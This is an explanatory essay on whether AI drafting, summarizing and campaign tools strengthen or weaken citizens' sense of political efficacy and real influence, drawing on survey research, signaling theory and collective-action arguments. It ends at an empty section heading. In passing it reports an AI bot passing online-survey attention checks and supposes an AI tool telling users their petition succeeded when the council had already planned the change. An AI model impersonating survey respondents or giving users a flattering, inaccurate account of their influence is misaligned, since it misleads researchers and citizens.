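# Whether AI tools restore or erode citizens' sense of political efficacy

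## What political efficacy is and what the dispute is about

Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand politics and take part in it, and that government will respond to people like oneself. Political scientists have asked about it in surveys since 1952, partly because people who hold this belief tend to vote and protest more. Language models, which are programs that read and write text, now do some of the work of political participation. Public bodies use them to summarize residents' comments, citizens use them to draft petitions and letters, and firms and advocacy groups use them to run campaigns. Some people expect these tools to give ordinary citizens more say over government. Others expect them to increase participation greatly without changing any decisions. They think this will discourage the people who took part and leave influence over policy to organized interests,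 meaning the firms, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups with the staff and money to pursue it.

### The concept and its survey questions

The term "political efficacy" comes from Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller, who studied the 1952 US presidential election at the University of Michigan. In *The Voter Decides* (1954), they defined it as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" on politics, and that doing one's civic duty is therefore worthwhile. According to Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008), they did not base their questions on a theory but chose them because they found them interesting and relevant to the politics of the day.

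The group read people five statements and later dropped one that did not fit with the rest. Two of the remaining four were "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think" and "People like me don't have any say about what the government does". The third was that politics and government sometimes "seem so complicated that a person like me can't really understand" them. The fourth was that voting is the only way for people like the respondent to have a say. The group counted disagreement with each of these four as a sign of efficacy.

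The statement about voting never worked well. Mokken (1969), in *Dutch-American comparisons of the 'sense of political efficacy'*, reanalyzed the 1952 answers of 1,799 Americans and the 1965 answers of 786 Dutch respondents. His coefficient of fit has an expected value of zero when people answer at random and a maximum of one, and he required every statement to reach at least 0.30. The voting statement reached 0.16 in the United States and 0.09 in the Netherlands. This is likely because people can disagree with it for opposite reasons. Some think they have other ways to be heard, while others think that even voting gives them no say.

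A deeper problem was that the original definition combined a belief about oneself with a belief about government. Robert Lane pointed this out in 1959, and George Balch showed in 1974 that survey answers form two separate but related groups. Researchers now call the first belief internal efficacy (I can understand politics and take part in it) and the second external efficacy (government and officials respond to people like me). Either can change without the other. A citizen may follow every council meeting closely and conclude from them that the council ignores people like her.

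In 1988, the American National Election Studies (ANES), the long-running academic survey that grew out of the Michigan work, added four better questions about internal efficacy. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, found that the answers measured a single belief, distinct from both external efficacy and trust in government. Understanding Society, a large British household survey, still uses typical ANES wording in its *Political efficacy module*. People use a five-point scale, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, to respond to the statement "I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics" and to another saying that they know more about politics than most people.

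All of these are reports of confidence rather than competence. *What is the best proxy for political knowledge in surveys?* likens knowledge questions to asking whether people know the parts of a car, and internal efficacy questions to asking whether they feel confident driving. The difference matters for AI tools because a person who sends a fluent letter written by a model may well feel more capable without having learned anything about the issue or the office that will receive it.

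External efficacy is easy to confuse with political trust. In *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, a report on a trial of new ANES questions, Shingles (1987) follows the sociologist William Gamson in distinguishing them. Trust is the expectation that government will do the right thing whether or not anyone takes part, while efficacy is the belief that taking part works. Citizens who trust the government therefore have no need to take part, while those who distrust officials have a reason to act, provided they think action can succeed. Shingles also separates beliefs about the people in office from beliefs about the rules. One trial question stated that candidates "are only interested in people's votes, not in their opinions", and another that "There are many legal ways for citizens to successfully influence what the government does". A person can agree with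 both, and a new consultation website might strengthen the second belief without changing the first. However, Shingles doubted that most respondents make such fine distinctions.

### Current levels

The most recent international figures come from a 2025 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD measured external efficacy by asking how far the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does". According to its *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 31% of people across the member countries surveyed believe they have a say. It measured internal efficacy by asking, "How confident are you in your own ability to participate in politics?" In the 19 countries with data from 2021, 2023 and 2025, the share who expressed confidence was 42% in 2021 and 40%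 in 2025, while the share who felt they had a say barely changed, from 31% to 32%.

The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents think voting influences what government does, far more than the 31% who think people like them have a say. More than a third of respondents therefore hold the first view but not the second. Among supporters of a governing party, 38% feel they have a say, compared with 25% of everyone else, so the answers partly reflect whose side won the last election.

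The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but it has the longest national series. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) combines the ANES answers about having a say and about whether officials care into a 0-to-100 index of external efficacy. The average fell from 67.8 in 1952 to 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024, a larger drop in the 24 years after 2000 than in the 48 years before.

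*Public Offices Don't Care*, a record of the question's wording over time, shows that people could also answer "neither agree nor disagree" from 1988, so comparisons across that year are rougher than comparisons after it. The share of people who agree to a face-to-face ANES interview also fell, from 61% in 2000 to 33% in 2024. If people who feel ignored by government are also the most likely to refuse an interview, the true level could be lower still. Even so, the drop of almost 25 points since 2000 does not look like an artifact. AI cannot explain much of it either, because most of the drop came before the public had chatbots to write with. Druckman and colleagues name demographic change, a transformed media environment and growing economic inequality as possible causes.

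### Feeling influential and being influential

Surveys of political efficacy measure what people believe about their influence. A citizen has real influence when officials decide or do something they would not have done without the citizen's action. People can have the belief without the influence, or the reverse.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes several cases that fit this division. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal program for poor urban neighborhoods, and she drew on that program and others like it. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the education program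 and create neighborhood credit institutions. The residents had real influence and presumably felt it, since they could watch the plan change, although Arnstein does not record their feelings.

New Haven, Connecticut, was a case of neither. Officials there called a large public meeting about a Model Cities proposal they had already drafted without the residents. Faced with a hostile crowd, they asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, which one observer compared to asking who favors motherhood. The vote decided nothing, and the audience knew it, but some residents went on to demand control of the program.

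Arnstein describes residents who felt influential but were not. Organizers collected their signatures for a neighborhood service center that would bring health, welfare and employment staff into one building. The signers proudly told their neighbors that they had helped create it. They discovered only after it opened that the center, at $2 million a year, did nothing except refer people to the same waiting lines at the same agencies across town, and that those agencies now refused to see anyone without a referral slip. A survey taken on the day they signed would probably have found their external efficacy high.

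The remaining combination, having influence without feeling it, is hard to document because the people who have it don't know to report it. Suppose a tenant writes to a city about a flaw in a draft housing rule. An official sees that she is right and deletes the clause, but never replies. When a survey interviewer later asks her whether officials care what people like her think, she says no, even though her letter changed the rule.

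Arnstein arranged participation on a ladder of eight rungs according to how much power citizens hold. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because they aim to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. She considered informing, consultation and placation tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. In a partnership, citizens can bargain with officials, and under delegated power and citizen control they hold most of the seats or run the program themselves. She criticized the lower rungs on the grounds that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless", because it lets officials claim that they considered every side.

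That argument gave rise to the idea of symbolic participation, which means taking part through a channel that has no effect on the decision. Arnstein ranked channels by who holds the power to decide, while the definition used here depends on whether the decision changed. Residents in Denver were only consulted, which is the fourth rung, but they still changed the plan. A low rung therefore makes symbolic participation likely but not certain. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and allowed that the real world might have 150 rungs with less distinct divisions between them.

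### Three kinds of AI tool and two expectations

The AI tools in dispute are used at different points in the political process. A summarizing tool reads thousands of comments or survey answers, groups them by theme and writes a digest for officials. A drafting tool takes a citizen's complaint or wish in everyday words and turns it into a petition, a letter or a formal objection. A campaign tool works toward a paying client's goal by writing many versions of a message for different audiences and helping to send them out or recruit people who will.

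Optimists argue that these tools remove obstacles that have kept ordinary people quiet. Many citizens have something to say but lack the time, the vocabulary or the knowledge of which office to contact, and officials who receive ten thousand comments cannot read them all. If AI helps citizens write and officials read, more people should feel able to take part, more of what they say should reach decision-makers, and some decisions should change as a result. On this view, both kinds of efficacy would rise, and the rise would be justified.

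Pessimists accept that the tools make participation easier but doubt that it will stay as valuable. Officials may discount letters that take no effort to write, or treat a tidy summary as proof that they have listened. As with Arnstein's service center, but on a larger scale, citizens would then get more chances to speak and more polite answers while the same people made the decisions. Once citizens noticed, they would have good reason to stop participating, while organized interests that can afford professional campaigns would continue.

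The two sides' claims are partly compatible. Drafting tools could raise internal efficacy, as the optimists hope, while a flood of letters lowers the influence of each one. A summary could also be accurate and still leave citizens without influence. Arnstein noted that survey after survey had found poor mothers asking for small playgrounds, because most did not know what else was on offer and assumed that a modest request stood the best chance. Had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Officials reading an accurate AI summary of those answers would still not have learned what the mothers would want if they knew their options.

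The public has not settled on either view. The OECD found that more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, and that fewer are confident governments will ensure fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight. But those questions are about how governments run services, and better services do not necessarily give citizens more say.

### What different kinds of study can show

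Evidence on these claims comes from studies with different designs. A cross-sectional survey questions people once, so it can show how common a belief is and which beliefs go together, but not which came first. In the OECD survey, 69% of people who feel they have a say trust their national government, against 22% of those who feel they have none, and the OECD calls voice "an important driver of trust". The same gap would appear if people who already trust the government rated their own say more highly. Demirci (2026), in *Adaptation of the internal political efficacy scale*, a study of 681 adults in Türkiye, therefore treats the links between internal efficacy and other attitudes only as associations. A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether efficacy rose before or after they took part, although something else, such as an exciting election, may have affected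 both. A randomized experiment assigns a tool or message by chance, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is an effect of that tool or message, at least for those people in that setting. When randomization isn't possible, difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received something with the change in a group that did not. If efficacy rose by five points in towns with a new program and by two points in towns without it, the program's estimated effect is three points, assuming that efficacy would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns. A case report, like Arnstein's accounts of Denver and New Haven, can establish that something happened and trace how, but not how often it happens.

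Most of these designs can measure either efficacy or influence, depending on what the researchers count. Asking citizens whether they feel heard measures efficacy. Measuring influence requires a record of what officials did and a way to estimate what they would have done anyway.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Druckman and colleagues note that experiments on volunteers recruited online often get the direction of an effect right, but surveys of such volunteers are much less reliable for estimating how common a belief is in the population. They also cite a test by Sean Westwood in which a fairly basic AI bot passed nearly all the usual checks in online surveys. An online poll that asks volunteers whether AI makes them feel heard may therefore include answers from AI. Face-to-face interviews almost remove this risk.

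## Why AI might strengthen or weaken citizens' influence

Most explanations of why people take part in politics compare costs with benefits. In the standard account, a person acts when

pB + D > C

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that acting will bring about the result she wants, and B is what that result is worth to her. D is the satisfaction she gets from acting whatever the result, such as the sense of having done her duty. C is the cost in time, effort and money. Political scientists developed the formula in the 1960s to explain voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so pB is close to zero, and without D the theory implied that voting was irrational. *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies* (Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer, 2024), a review of research on turnout, still starts from a simple version of the formula.

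When someone takes part even though pB is tiny, one can always say that her D must have been large, and no evidence could disprove it. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting what happens when one term changes than for explaining why a particular person took part.

External efficacy is a person's belief about how likely their participation is to change the outcome. Internal efficacy reduces the effort they expect participation to take, because someone who feels able to understand a planning notice expects less trouble in answering it.

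### When a cheap letter is worth sending

Suppose a resident wants a safer road crossing, which she values at 100 units (all numbers here are invented). She thinks a letter has a 5% chance of getting it, and writing one would give her 2 units of satisfaction but take 10 units of effort. Her expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7, which is less than the effort, so she doesn't write. If an AI drafting tool cuts the effort to 1 unit, she writes the letter.

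Optimists have this case in mind. But with the tool, she would write even if she thought the letter had no chance of influencing the council, because the satisfaction of 2 exceeds the effort of 1. Before the tool existed, she would have written only if she thought the chance was above 8%. If the council has already made up its mind, her letter is symbolic participation. A rise in the number of letters is therefore poor evidence that people feel more influential, and no evidence that they are more influential.

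Now suppose the council ignores her. Her estimate of p may fall to zero, and she may also get less satisfaction from writing. If D drops to 0.5, the left side is 0.5, the cost is still 1, and she stops. Neither change alone would have stopped her, since she would have kept writing with p at zero and D at 2, or with p at 5% and D at 0.5. The pessimists' prediction that ignored citizens will give up therefore depends on their losing both the hope of success and the pleasure of taking part. A council that sends warm automatic replies might keep D above 1 for years, and residents would then keep sending letters that change nothing. The prediction would be wrong if people who got no answer kept writing as often as people who got one.

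### What a letter tells the official who reads it

The effort of writing a letter also matters to whoever receives it. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. They report the same pressure on courts, newspapers and lawmakers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, collects evidence on 50 kinds of interaction, including letters to elected officials, comments on proposed regulations, petitions and requests for public records.

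This friction kept the number of letters within what staff could read. It also filtered out people who cared less. With the resident's original numbers (p at 5%, D at 2 and C at 10), only people who valued the crossing at more than 160 would have written, so an official who opened a letter could infer that the sender wanted the crossing badly. Once C falls to 1, people write no matter how much they value the crossing, and the official can no longer infer this.

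Economists call such a letter a costly signal. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) explains that, in theory, a signal becomes more credible the more time, effort, emotion or reputation the sender has to spend on it. Rasmusen (1993) applied the idea to messages that convey only that the sender badly wants to change a politician's mind. Such a message proves nothing about the issue, but it can persuade the politician that the issue is worth looking into.

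*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) analyzes mass protest. In the model, a political leader takes a cue from the size of the protest but knows that some extremists will turn out whatever the facts are. The leader therefore discounts the turnout to account for these extremists, and changes policy only if the estimated number of moderates who took the trouble to protest passes a threshold.

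Another example with invented numbers shows how easier letter-writing could affect an office that serves 10,000 constituents. Five hundred of them care strongly about an issue, and the rest care little. AI makes both groups more likely to write, but it has much more effect on those who care little, because the effort of writing had held them back.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from the 500 who care strongly | 200 (40% write) | 300 (60% write) |
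| Letters from the other 9,500 | 95 (1% write) | 1,900 (20% write) |
| Share of letters from people who care strongly | 68% | 14% |
| Letters read by an office with time for 300 | All 295 | About one in seven of 2,200 |

The office is worse off in two ways. First, about one in seven letters now comes from someone who cares strongly, down from about two in three. Second, the office can no longer read every letter. If it reads 300 chosen at random, about 41 will be from people who care strongly, compared with 200 before, even though more of those people wrote.

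An AI reading tool could go through all 2,200 letters in minutes, which would restore the lost reading capacity but not the 68%. If drafting tools have made every letter equally fluent and urgent, the office can no longer tell from the text which 300 senders would once have spent an evening writing. The office could ask people to telephone or come to a meeting instead, but that would again keep busy people out.

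How much this matters depends on what officials want from their mail. An office that wants to know what constituents in general think may be better off with the 2,200 letters, because the share from people who care strongly, 14%, is closer than 68% to their 5% share of the constituency. Easier letter writing could also give officials new information. In Lohmann's model, moderates who are nearly indifferent don't act because it isn't worth the effort, so the leader never learns what they know. If letters were easier to write, some of that information could reach the leader, provided people wrote only when they had something to report. Some letters also persuade through content that an official can check. If a tenant points out a contradiction in a draft housing rule, the official can check it whether the letter took her three hours or one minute to write, and a reading tool might find her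 point among thousands.

### Evidence that cheap writing weakens the signal

The best measurements come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) scored how closely proposals fitted coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a price. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better fitted to the job raised a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for well-fitted proposals fell sharply, and such proposals no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

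Narayanan also cites Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), a study of five million cover letters on the same site. AI use raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%. Each applicant had a good reason to use the tool, but their combined use made tailored letters less useful to employers, who turned to work history instead.

The comparison with politics is loose because officials have more information about citizens than employers had about workers. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, the other things employers could see about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Officials have polls, public meetings and elections. Readers may also be slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. Until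 they adjust, citizens who use AI may gain from it.

The number of messages legislators receive had become a weaker political signal well before language models. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, notes that sending ten thousand e-mails had come to cost about the same as sending one hundred. In a survey of US state legislators, message volume had no effect on their responses on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. Cluverius argues that legislators now judge messages by whether they trust the source. He also told a lobbyists' association, in Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'*, that legislators want to know how a policy affects a person's own life. Form e-mails lacked this information, so personal letters kept some of their value. AI can produce personal letters almost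 as cheaply as form e-mails, including letters that describe invented experiences.

If effort no longer signals how much people care about an issue, poor people may lose the most influence. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2020) compared roll-call votes in the US Congress from the early and mid-1990s with protests over civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties reported in the *New York Times*. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than those of better-resourced ones. Gause's explanation is that protesting is harder for these groups, so they do it only when an issue matters greatly to them. AI doesn't make marching easier, but if the same logic holds for letters, a tool that makes writing equally easy for everyone removes an advantage that disadvantaged groups had.

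Researchers could directly test whether the dilution in the example matters by asking officials to judge from their mail which issues their constituents feel most strongly about, and comparing the answers with a poll. If officials judged as accurately after drafting tools spread as before, the dilution would matter little in practice.

### Whether cheaper participation helps those with the least time and skill

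The optimists' main argument is that AI could help people who now rarely take part. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) notes that few people speak in public comment periods and that those who do are unrepresentative of the community, which earlier research has documented well. Writing a formal objection is harder for a cleaner with two jobs than for a retired lawyer, so a tool that writes it should help the cleaner more.

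Electoral reform is a cautionary example, because its supporters reasoned in the same way. *The Perverse Consequences of Electoral Reform in the United States* (Berinsky, 2005) reviewed studies of postal, early, absentee and Internet voting, which all make it easier for registered people to cast a ballot. These reforms may have raised turnout slightly, but they made voters less representative of the population because they mainly helped people who already voted occasionally. Over five Oregon elections in the early 1990s, 25% of registered voters took part every time, 10% never did and 65% voted in some elections but not others. The occasional voters had more education, money and political interest than people who never voted, and they tended to miss elections because of illness, bad weather or a business trip. Postal voting removed those obstacles but did little for people who stayed away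 because they were not interested, since becoming interested and informed takes much more effort than going to the polls.

By analogy, a drafting tool would mainly help people who already write two letters a year to write ten. However, not every reform worked out as Berinsky describes. Scholars Strategy Network's *Do Election Reforms Promote Equal Participation?* reports that the income gap in voting shrank after states let people register at the polls on election day. People no longer had to work out a separate procedure weeks in advance. AI tools may also make procedures easier to work out because, unlike a postal ballot, they can explain a notice and name the office to write to. Even so, the user has to know that a decision is coming and care enough to ask.

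The way people use chatbots for politics fits a rise in internal efficacy better than a rise in the number of activists. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, under a broad definition that included dealing with government offices. In 64.7% of the political messages, users wanted information or an explanation. Another 13.0% were about writing, and 11.8% were about processing documents. Mobilization, party organizing and explicit help with public agencies or the law together made up just over 1%. These figures are approximate because human coders and the model that classified the messages agreed on a message's purpose only 64% of the time. The conversations also don't come from a random sample of users.

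In the one collection that recorded location, political content was more common in sub-Saharan Africa (5.8% of conversations) than in North America (2.3%). Zu suggests that people may be using AI in place of information that is scarce or censored, but also that those who use chatbots where access is rare may be unusually interested in politics. The data can't separate these explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model in which better-informed people receive more informative advice with less political tilt, which is a theoretical reason to doubt that AI helps the least informed most.

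The argument would fail if a city gave every resident a free drafting tool and the additional letters came mostly from groups that already wrote to officials. It would gain support if the gap in income or education between writers and non-writers narrowed more in that city than in comparable ones. Even then, whether more equal participation led to more equal influence would depend on what officials did with the letters.

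### Why organized interests might gain more

The opposing argument goes back to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily act in their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Scholars had assumed that people with a common interest would pursue it together, just as individuals pursue their own interests. Olson reasoned that every member benefits if the group succeeds, including those who did nothing, and one member's effort makes almost no difference to the outcome. Members of a large group therefore act only if someone compels them or offers a separate reward for contributing. In a small group, one member's share of the gain can be large enough to make acting alone worthwhile.

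Suppose a new rule on fees would cost each of a million tenants $50 a year and bring five large landlords $10 million each, so that each side has $50 million at stake. A tenant whose letter cuts the chance that the rule passes by one in 100,000 gains a twentieth of a cent on average. A landlord who spends $200,000 on a lobbyist and raises the chance by five percentage points gains an average of $500,000 before the fee, so the landlords hire the lobbyist while most tenants do nothing.

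AI reduces the effort for both sides, but a minute of a tenant's time is still worth more than a twentieth of a cent. D, the satisfaction of writing, could still motivate her. Olson allowed that altruistic or irrational people might sometimes act for their group, but he thought this usually had no practical importance. He is less likely to be right when acting takes one minute, so AI may well bring many more tenants into the argument.

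The landlords can send far more letters, though. The tenant has one letter to send, while a trade association that has paid once for legal arguments and a list of supporters can produce ten thousand different letters at almost no extra cost. If officials then give all letters less weight, the association still has its lobbyist, its lawyers and its relationships with legislators. Cluverius's finding about trust also suggests an advantage for organizations that legislators have dealt with for years, because they have a reputation that a first-time writer lacks. The Schneier on Security essay says the same tools equalize power when they help a citizen tell a legislator about her own experience, and concentrate it when corporate interests use them to misrepresent the public. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2026) finds a similar tension and predicts that the outcome will depend less on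 the technology than on regulation, competition, political leadership and how organizations adopt it.

Olson's critics make arguments that also apply here. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) notes that politicians sometimes champion people who have not organized. Franklin Roosevelt's administration started a federal pension program before retirees thought of themselves as a group, and the program created the constituency. Scattered interests can also ally with concentrated ones, as consumers did with exporters against trade barriers. The article adds that the Web had made it "ridiculously easy" for people to find each other and organize. That was true, but Cluverius's survey four years later suggests that this ease had made large numbers of messages less persuasive. The arguments about sympathetic politicians and alliances are more convincing, since neither depends on how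 many letters people send.

Testing the argument that organized interests gain more from AI tools requires looking at what officials change. Neither individual campaigns nor a count of the AI-written letters that firms send would settle the question. If unorganized citizens obtained a growing share of the amendments to draft rules after the tools spread, the argument would be wrong. A growing share for trade associations would support it, provided the same shift had not already been under way.

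### Whose judgment a letter expresses

The political scientists Chris Anderson and Elena Pro question an assumption behind both arguments so far, that citizens know what they want and need help only with saying it. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), which presents their article in *Perspectives on Politics*, explains that AI tools shape people's views by helping them interpret information and put those views into words. The tools can make it easier to participate while weakening the independence of people's judgment. They can also help people reflect on what they want while limiting their ability to act on it effectively. Anderson and Pro call this tension the autonomy paradox. In their account, citizens losing the ability to know whether a political opinion is their own is a deeper danger than someone manipulating them.

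Two tenants might each use an AI tool to write to their city about the same housing rule. One dictates her complaint and has the tool put it into formal language. The other asks the tool what to say and sends whatever it writes. The tool saves both the same effort, and both might say in a survey that they feel more able to take part. If the city then changes the rule because of the letters, both have had real influence, but only the first has clearly moved the rule toward something she wanted. A third tenant might use a chatbot to think the rule through carefully but have no influence because an automated filter discards the letter.

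One objection is that political opinions have rarely been independent. Zu notes that citizens have long relied on shortcuts and on the opinions of people they follow instead of mastering policy themselves. A union member who signs the union's form letter has also borrowed an opinion, but she knows whose it is and can leave the union if she comes to disagree with it. A chatbot's suggestion has no declared side, and very many people consult models from a few companies.

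Only 8.2% of political conversations in Zu's largest collection included the user's own opinion. In the rest, users may have wanted only facts, or they may have had no view yet and adopted one from the answer, and Zu's data fit either explanation.

An experiment could test whether AI drafting tools help people express their own judgment or replace it. Researchers would ask people for their position on a local issue, give a randomly chosen half a drafting tool, and compare everyone's letters with their earlier answers. If the tool users' letters matched their stated positions as well as the others' did, and they could still explain and defend their requests a week later, there would be little reason to worry that using AI for drafting replaces people's judgment. There would be strong reason to worry if tools with opposite slants led similar people to ask their council for opposite things.

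## Survey evidence on whether efficacy leads people to participate

The cost-benefit account predicts that people with a stronger sense of efficacy will participate more, and surveys have found this pattern for decades. Whether efficacy causes participation is much less certain, and part of the optimists' case depends on it doing so. When a drafting tool makes a resident feel capable, that feeling will bring her back to the next consultation only if efficacy itself leads people to act.

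### How closely efficacy and participation go together

*How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation* (Oser, Grinson and colleagues, 2022) combines 184 estimates from 48 studies covering 51,860 respondents in 28 countries. The surveys took place between 2000 and 2016, before the public had chatbots. Each study asked the same people about their efficacy, their offline participation and their online participation, such as signing a petition on a website or contacting an official through social media.

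The link between efficacy and participation was about as strong online as offline, and the small differences in the table could be due to chance. The team had expected a weaker link online. Critics had dismissed online activism as "slacktivism", a token gesture that takes little effort and achieves nothing. If participants agreed, people who took part online should have felt no more influential than people who did not.

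| Average correlation with efficacy | Offline participation | Online participation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correlation | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| After accounting for other differences between people | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. If half of a town's residents scored high on efficacy and half of all residents took part in politics, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that 69% of the high scorers took part, compared with 31% of the low scorers. With a correlation of 0.14, the figures would be 57% and 43%.

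The second row is the better, though imperfect, guide to what efficacy might do by itself. Only 14 of the 41 datasets supplied simple correlations, so the two rows describe different sets of surveys. Accounting for other differences can also hide part of what efficacy does. If efficacy leads people to follow the news, and following the news leads them to participate, a model that holds attention to the news constant will leave out that effect.

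Even if efficacy caused all of the smaller correlation, an AI tool would have to change people's beliefs a great deal to change their behavior noticeably. A tool that raised efficacy by half a standard deviation would raise participation by about 0.07 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Results also varied widely around the average. The team estimated that a new survey could plausibly find anything from a weak negative link (−0.11) to a moderately strong positive one (0.38). All the studies relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Only seven used random telephone samples, and ten surveyed university students.

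Oser and colleagues found no difference between online and offline participation in their link with either internal or external efficacy. They note that earlier research on offline participation generally found a stronger link with internal than with external efficacy. *Powerless in the digital age?* (2023), a review of 193 studies, found that digital media use was also linked more strongly with internal efficacy, though the link with external efficacy was still positive. This is only indirect evidence about participation, because using digital media includes reading about politics as well as taking part in it.

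In their 1993 book on American participation, Steven Rosenstone and John Mark Hansen found the opposite order, with external efficacy a much better predictor. However, they warned in a footnote that they had used answers people gave just after an election. Someone whose candidate has just won may feel that officials listen, so the election result could have produced part of the link. The ANES has usually asked its efficacy questions after elections, so the same doubt applies to much of the American evidence.

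None of these figures measures real influence. The link could be just as strong if officials never read a single petition.

### Whether the belief or the act comes first

Only eight of the 48 studies had interviewed the same people more than once, so Oser and colleagues could not tell whether efficacy or participation came first. Researchers with one-time surveys have had to assume a direction, and most assume that efficacy leads to participation. Ikeda, Kobayashi and Hoshimoto (2007) assumed the reverse when they analyzed surveys from 22 countries. They argued that taking part gives people a clearer picture of how the political system works, and so a stronger feeling that participation matters. Their data fitted this account, but the same kind of data had also fitted the usual one.

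The timing of survey questions makes the problem worse. Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational Choice and the Dynamics of Collective Political Action*, argue that the study of protest has suffered because researchers could not use people's beliefs to predict their later actions. A typical survey asks what people believe today and what they did last year. If someone joined a march last spring and now says that marching works, she may believe it because she took part.

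A panel survey can partly separate these possibilities. Efficacy and participation may each increase the other, so researchers make two comparisons. They take people who participated equally in the first round of interviews and check whether those with higher efficacy participated more by the second round. They also take people whose efficacy was equal at first and check whether those who had participated more ended up with higher efficacy.

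The political scientist Steven Finkel applied this approach in the 1980s. Oser and colleagues cite his 1985 article, *Reciprocal Effects of Participation and Political Efficacy*, as evidence that participation and efficacy can each increase the other. His 1987 article, *The Effects of Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Support*, used West German interviews from the mid-1970s to compare the effects of different political acts. Campaigning for a party influenced efficacy, while voting increased support for the system of government. Peaceful protest had little effect on either attitude, and aggressive acts strongly reduced support for the system.

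The differences between acts matter here because AI tools make some acts much easier than others. Campaign work takes weeks, brings people into contact with one another and lets them see some results of their work, which may be why it changed how capable or influential they felt. Sending a letter that a model drafted in one minute takes little time and offers little contact or visible result. An increase in participation will therefore not necessarily teach people that they have influence.

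Gastil and Xenos, in *Of Attitudes and Engagement*, interviewed 2,872 residents of the Pacific Northwest in two rounds around the 2004 US elections. They also found that participation and civic attitudes, including both kinds of efficacy, influenced each other, in a pattern they describe as complex. But two rounds of interviews cannot rule out that a lasting difference between people, such as a confident temperament, raises both efficacy and participation.

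More recent work casts doubt on how much voting changes people. In *Is Voting Transformative?*, Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, such as a minimum age, who should be alike in everything except what the cutoff allows them to do. They applied it to a large two-round survey of young Americans and added a meta-analysis of other studies that could isolate the effect of voting. People induced to vote turned out at much higher rates but were otherwise no different from similar people who had not been induced, and the estimates were precise. This weakens Finkel's finding that voting builds support for the system, but not his result on campaigning, which demands far more of people.

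### How success and anger might link the two

The ANES interviewed the same Americans in 1990 and again around the 1992 presidential election, and their answers suggest how efficacy and participation might reinforce each other. Political scientists counted respondents as threatened if they expected a win by the candidate they thought was worse on most of six issues, such as the economy and health care. Among threatened people, those with higher internal efficacy were more likely to become angry, and anger went with more participation. Fear did not link efficacy to participation in this way. Perhaps people who feel able to act are more likely to respond to a threat with anger, which pushes them to do something about it.

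Anger explained only about a tenth of the link between internal efficacy and participation among threatened respondents, and it did so mainly among younger people, who were still forming political habits. Emotions did not link external efficacy to participation.

In the same interviews, people's internal efficacy rose after successful participation. Success makes people feel capable, which makes them more likely to take part again, and over several elections this could become a habit. But success here meant being on the winning side of a presidential election, and the result would have been the same without any one of them. An AI tool could similarly raise users' confidence by telling them their petition had succeeded when the council had already planned the change.

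Easy success has other drawbacks. Researchers who followed civic programs for young people over two and a half years came to question the common view that a successful community project necessarily prepares students for democratic life, and they saw some value in projects that ran into obstacles. A student who gets a park bench installed with the mayor's support learns that she can get things done, but she may learn little about what happens when officials refuse.

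### Education, money and inherited traits

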